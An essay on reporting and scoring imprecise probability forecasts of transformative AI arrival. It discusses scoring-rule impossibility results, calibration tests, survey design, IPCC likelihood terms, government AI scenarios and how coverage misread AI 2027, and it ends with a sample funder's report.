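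Counting failures also involves weights. The water plan failed in 60% of the 200 cases, but it would have failed in only 40% if the analysts had added 100 wetter cases in which it succeeded. Anyone who reads the 60% as the chance of failure is assuming the cases are equally likely, which is like giving the three forecasters equal weights.

The objection is much weaker when one plan does at least as well as the other in every future. If the adaptive water plan fails only in futures where the original also fails, no weighting of the futures can make the original fail less often. But when the plans fail in different futures, which one looks better can depend on which futures are included. A comment on *Model-based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* suggests letting the people affected help choose the scenarios. That would make the choice fairer and easier to challenge, though a group can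 overlook a future too.

Another response is to bring probabilities in openly at the end. Lempert and colleagues recommend asking what someone would have to believe in order to choose one option over another. The funder's original emergency program is worth 40 more than building in EARLY, and 30 less in both MIDDLE and LATE. If p is the probability of EARLY, the program is therefore better when

40p > 30(1 − p),

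which means when p is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Of the three forecasters, only forecaster one gives EARLY a probability that high. The funder doesn't have to choose a number for EARLY, or weights for the forecasters, but does have to judge whether the case for a probability above 0.43 is good enough to act on.

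## Scoring and reporting imprecise forecasts

A forecaster can avoid being wrong about transformative AI by saying only that the probability of EARLY is between 0 and 1. The funder who read three forecasts and answered "0.05 to 0.50" was trying to be honest, but a suspicious reader might think that answer was evasive too, though less so. The Brier score applies to a single probability, so judges need another way to tell an honest interval from an evasive one.

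The probabilities in the funder's interval get Brier scores from 0.25 to 0.90 if EARLY happens, and from 0.0025 to 0.25 if it doesn't. Judges could use the best score in each range, but then an interval of 0 to 1 would always get a perfect score of 0. If they use the worst, the funder does at least as well by answering 0.50, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. They could also score the midpoint, 0.275, but that ignores the interval's width. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities for a Medical Expert System* (2013) similarly turns imprecise assessments into precise ones before applying the Brier score.

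### Why one number isn't enough

*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, a 2011 conference paper by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, proves that no standard scoring rule makes an honest interval strictly the best report. A standard rule here is one that gives a single real number and changes smoothly as the forecast changes. The proof assumes that nobody has reason to prefer a forecast that scores worse whatever happens. A fuller version of the paper appeared in 2012.

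For example, suppose a rule agrees with the Brier score on precise forecasts and gives the interval [0.05, 0.50] a penalty of 0.36 if EARLY happens. A precise forecast of 0.40 gets the same penalty if EARLY happens, and 0.16 if it doesn't. If the interval's penalty is 0.16 or more when EARLY doesn't happen, the funder can report 0.40 instead and do no worse. If it is less than 0.16, a person whose credence is 0.40 will do better by reporting the interval. Either way, one of them has no reason to report honestly. The same argument works with any other penalty between 0 and 1 in place of 0.36.

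Adding a penalty for width, which seems the natural repair, creates new problems. Seidenfeld and colleagues try adding the interval's width to the best score in the interval, where lower is better. The interval [0.25, 0.75] then scores 9/16 whatever happens, while a flat 0.50 scores 1/4, so nobody would report the interval. A smaller penalty can reward people for reporting intervals they don't believe. If judges add only 0.2 times the width, someone with a precise credence of 0.25 expects to score about 0.19 by reporting it and 0.15 by reporting [0.05, 0.50]. If judges add 0.4 times the width, that interval scores 0.43 if the event happens and 0.18 if it doesn't, which is worse in both cases than the 0.42 and 0.12 for a flat 0.35.

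In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem against James Joyce, who defends imprecise credences and also holds that we should judge credences by their closeness to the truth. They argue that the two views are incompatible. Joyce's defenders could reply that closeness to the truth needn't be a single number, but they would then have to explain how to compare two forecasts when each is better in a different respect.

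### Rules that relax the assumptions

Seidenfeld and colleagues offer such an account by scoring the two ends separately. For a reported lower end x, the penalty is (1 − x)² if the event happens and 1 + x² if it doesn't. Someone whose probability is P therefore expects a penalty of

1 − 2Px + x².

The expected penalty is largest when P is smallest. A cautious forecaster who wants to keep the worst expected penalty low will therefore use P = 0.05, which makes x = 0.05 the best report. A mirror-image rule makes 0.50 the best report for the upper end.

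Judges can't add the two penalties, because an honest "0 to 1" would total 2, while a flat 0.50 would total only 1.5 whatever happens. They have to rank forecasters on one end of the range and use the other only to break ties. This keeps everyone honest but would be an unusual way to run a tournament.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proposes a different solution, in which the forecaster receives a share of what the decision-maker gains by acting on the report. If the decision-maker announces that they will average the two ends, "0.05 to 0.50" earns as much as 0.275, and the forecaster has no reason to reveal the width. So the decision-maker announces only the odds of using each weighting of the two ends, collects the report, and then draws a weighting at random. If the draw puts all the weight on the lower end, the payment depends only on the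 0.05, and likewise for the upper end and the 0.50. The forecaster does best across all the draws only by reporting their true interval.

This gets around the theorem, but only under two strong assumptions. Forecasters must judge their own prospects using whatever weighting the decision-maker draws. The decision must also be sensitive enough that any change in probability changes the best action, which isn't the case for a funder choosing among three options.

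Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, also think that an imprecise forecast can be judged only relative to a decision and to assumptions about how the data arise. They score a forecast by the loss that follows when a pessimistic user acts on it. In the funder's original choice, a pessimist will build capacity with the three forecasts or with no information, so the honest and evasive forecasts score the same. A $3 ticket that pays $100 on EARLY separates them. A pessimist with the three forecasts buys it, because it is worth at least $5, but one with no information refuses. Judges therefore need to score forecasts on a variety of decisions.

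Fröhlich and Williamson's version of calibration treats the forecaster as an insurer who offers to cover the user's losses for a premium equal to the highest expected loss in the forecast. In the worst case that the assumptions allow, a calibrated forecaster breaks even in the long run. An evasive forecaster charges too much. With precise forecasts, good scores and calibration go together, but Fröhlich and Williamson found that the best-scoring imprecise forecast need not be calibrated, so anyone running a tournament would have to decide whether scores or calibration matters more.

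### Checks that judges could run now

EARLY resolves only once, so practical checks have to use other questions. Each forecast in a credal set should come with probabilities for events in the next year or two. For example, the three forecasters gave the 2027 research project chances of 0.56, 0.39 and 0.28, so the funder could publish a range of 0.28 to 0.56. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited people to predict that year's benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion, all of which would suit this purpose.

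Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, tests a batch of such questions by checking whether the number of events that happen falls between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. For 20 questions like the research project, the number should be between 5.6 and 11.2. As Höltgen notes, a range of "0 to 1" always passes, so judges should also publish the average width of each forecaster's ranges and, when two forecasters pass, prefer the one with the narrower ranges.

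Anyone scoring these forecasts should also allow for luck. If a forecaster answers "0.20 to 0.30" to 20 questions, the observed frequency will fall in that range only if four to six of the events happen. Even if the events are independent and each has a probability of exactly 0.25, the count will fall outside four to six 44% of the time. A single burst of AI progress could also cause enough of the events to push the count above six.

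With far more data, judges could use the test in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025). It checks whether any mixture of the predictions in a set is calibrated, and the mixture can vary from case to case. That would suit AI, where forecaster one might predict benchmarks better and forecaster three the economy. If no mixture passes, the set probably leaves out the truth. But the test comes from machine learning, where thousands of examples are common, and a few dozen resolved questions would reveal little.

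Short-term questions can also favour forecasters who underestimate a risk. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. It takes 50 years to happen on average, and until it does, people who say 0% have a better record than people who say 2%. A narrow interval close to zero would score very well for the same reason.

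Payment dates matter too, because the question can resolve as soon as EARLY happens, but "no" has to wait until the end of 2030. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that forecasters who prefer money sooner then have an incentive to misreport. If forecaster two values a reward for "no" at 80% of the same reward for "yes", their best report rises from 0.20 to about 0.24. Paying everyone on the same day removes this incentive, but it doesn't address Sempere's concern that a prize may be worth little to someone who already enjoys the wealth that transformative AI could bring.

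A pooled precise forecast is a useful benchmark if judges subtract its score rather than divide by it. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) warns that "skill scores" made by dividing can give forecasters a reason to misreport their probabilities. If judges divided each penalty by that of the 0.25 average, forecaster two's best report would fall from 0.20 to about 0.03, because the average forecast's penalty is so small when EARLY doesn't happen. For an imprecise forecast, judges could also check whether the pooled forecast does worse on the questions with wide intervals. If it doesn't, the widths aren't very informative.

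### Asking people for bounds

Surveys could begin with the median. After the usual questions, they could ask for the earliest and latest years that the respondent would defend as the year when the chance reaches 50%. The funder would answer "2030" and "some time after 2040", since these are the medians of forecasters one and three. Many people would probably give an ordinary range of arrival dates by mistake, so asking for their 10% and 90% dates first would help. Surveys could also ask whether respondents expect to narrow the bounds just by thinking longer. Those who say yes may have a definite credence that they haven't yet identified.

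Adding bounds to the median alone would raise the number of answers from three to five, and adding them to all three points would raise it to nine. That is a lot to ask of forecasters, who Sempere points out are mostly hobbyists and spend little time on each question. It seems sensible to ask for bounds only on the few questions where a decision depends on them. Sempere also complains that AI forecasting questions are rarely tied to particular decisions, so organisers would first have to identify those decisions.

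To keep new surveys comparable with old ones, organisers should leave the original question unchanged and ask it first. They should also be careful when pooling answers, because averaging the ends of experts' intervals can produce a range that no expert accepts. For example, if one expert answers 0.10 to 0.20 and another 0.60 to 0.70, the average is 0.35 to 0.45. Organisers can avoid this problem by publishing the individual intervals.

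Tournaments could instead ask for the highest price at which someone would buy a ticket and the lowest at which they would sell it. But Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that traders can gain by quoting a buying price below the most they would pay, which would make forecasts look less precise than they are.

### Likelihood, confidence and scenarios

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses two scales to report uncertain forecasts to governments. The likelihood scale gives each term a range of probability, so "very likely" means 90 to 100%, "likely" 66 to 100% and "unlikely" 0 to 33%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality of the evidence and the extent of agreement.

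The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public understood the likelihood terms. People took "very likely" and "very unlikely" to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numbers beside the words brought their interpretations closer to the intended meanings.

Numbers would be even more important for EARLY, because 0.05 to 0.50 doesn't fit any of the panel's likelihood terms. A separate statement of confidence would also be useful, but "low confidence that AI will arrive by 2030" sounds like "AI probably won't arrive by 2030". Saying "the evidence doesn't support a single figure" instead would be harder to misread.

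Official reports on AI have mostly used scenarios. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) describes four, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and calls them all plausible. In Shackle's terms, none of them would be surprising. This is useful to a government that had ruled one out, but the four cover nearly everything that could happen, so the forecast can hardly be wrong. A minister also can't learn from it whether to give acceleration a probability of 5% or 50%.

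The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* notes that these scenarios contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. Officials who find a similar range of futures in both shouldn't count the two documents as independent evidence.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's GO-Science, describes five scenarios, ranging from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". GO-Science presents them as tools for testing policies, not as predictions, and says the real future may combine parts of all five. It does make one prediction, that AI will have a profound impact by 2030, and calls this clear. That prediction would be more useful to readers with a definition of "profound" and a probability.

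### How AI 2027 became a prediction

A disclaimer may not be enough to stop people from reading a scenario as a forecast. Lifland told AXRP that the group wrote *AI 2027* because there were no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. When it appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. One author has said that the scenario's events moved at roughly their 80th percentile for speed. But many readers took the year in the title as the date the authors expected.

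In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* listed mistakes in coverage by outlets including the *Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Independent*. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a substantial delay, but measuring from 2027 made it look about a year longer. Some articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a date from the group's website that was based on Lifland's settings.

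The AI Futures Project accepts some of the blame, because it hadn't displayed its medians prominently. In an online discussion, one author agreed that focusing on 2027 may have been a mistake and suggested a stronger disclaimer. A critic replied that more disclaimers wouldn't help, since the detailed story, the footnotes and the statistical models all made the work look more certain than it was. The critic seems to be right, because *AI 2027* already mentioned its uncertainty several times and the articles still misreported it.

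An imprecise forecast might not have fared better. A journalist who sees "5 to 50%" can write "experts see 50% chance of transformative AI by 2030" without inventing anything. The safest approach is to put both ends of the range in the opening sentence and keep single years out of the title.

### A model report

For the running example, the funder could publish something like this:

> Three forecasters put the chance that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2030 at 5%, 20% and 50%. For arrival by the end of 2040, they give 30%, 55% and 80%. All three define transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. We have no good evidence about which forecaster is most reliable, so we use the whole range: 5 to 50% for 2030 and 30 to 80% for 2040, though the true answer could lie outside it. The year in which the chance reaches one half could be as early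 as 2030 or later than 2040, and we do not predict a particular year. A simple average gives 25% for 2030 and 55% for 2040. Giving half the weight to the highest forecast would raise the 2030 average to 31%, and giving half to the lowest would reduce it to 20%. The forecasters give a 28 to 56% chance that an AI system will complete a specified research project in 2027. If one does, our range for 2030 will move to 14 to 71%. The emergency program has a higher expected value than steady capacity-building only if the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is above 43%, and one of the three forecasters puts it that high.
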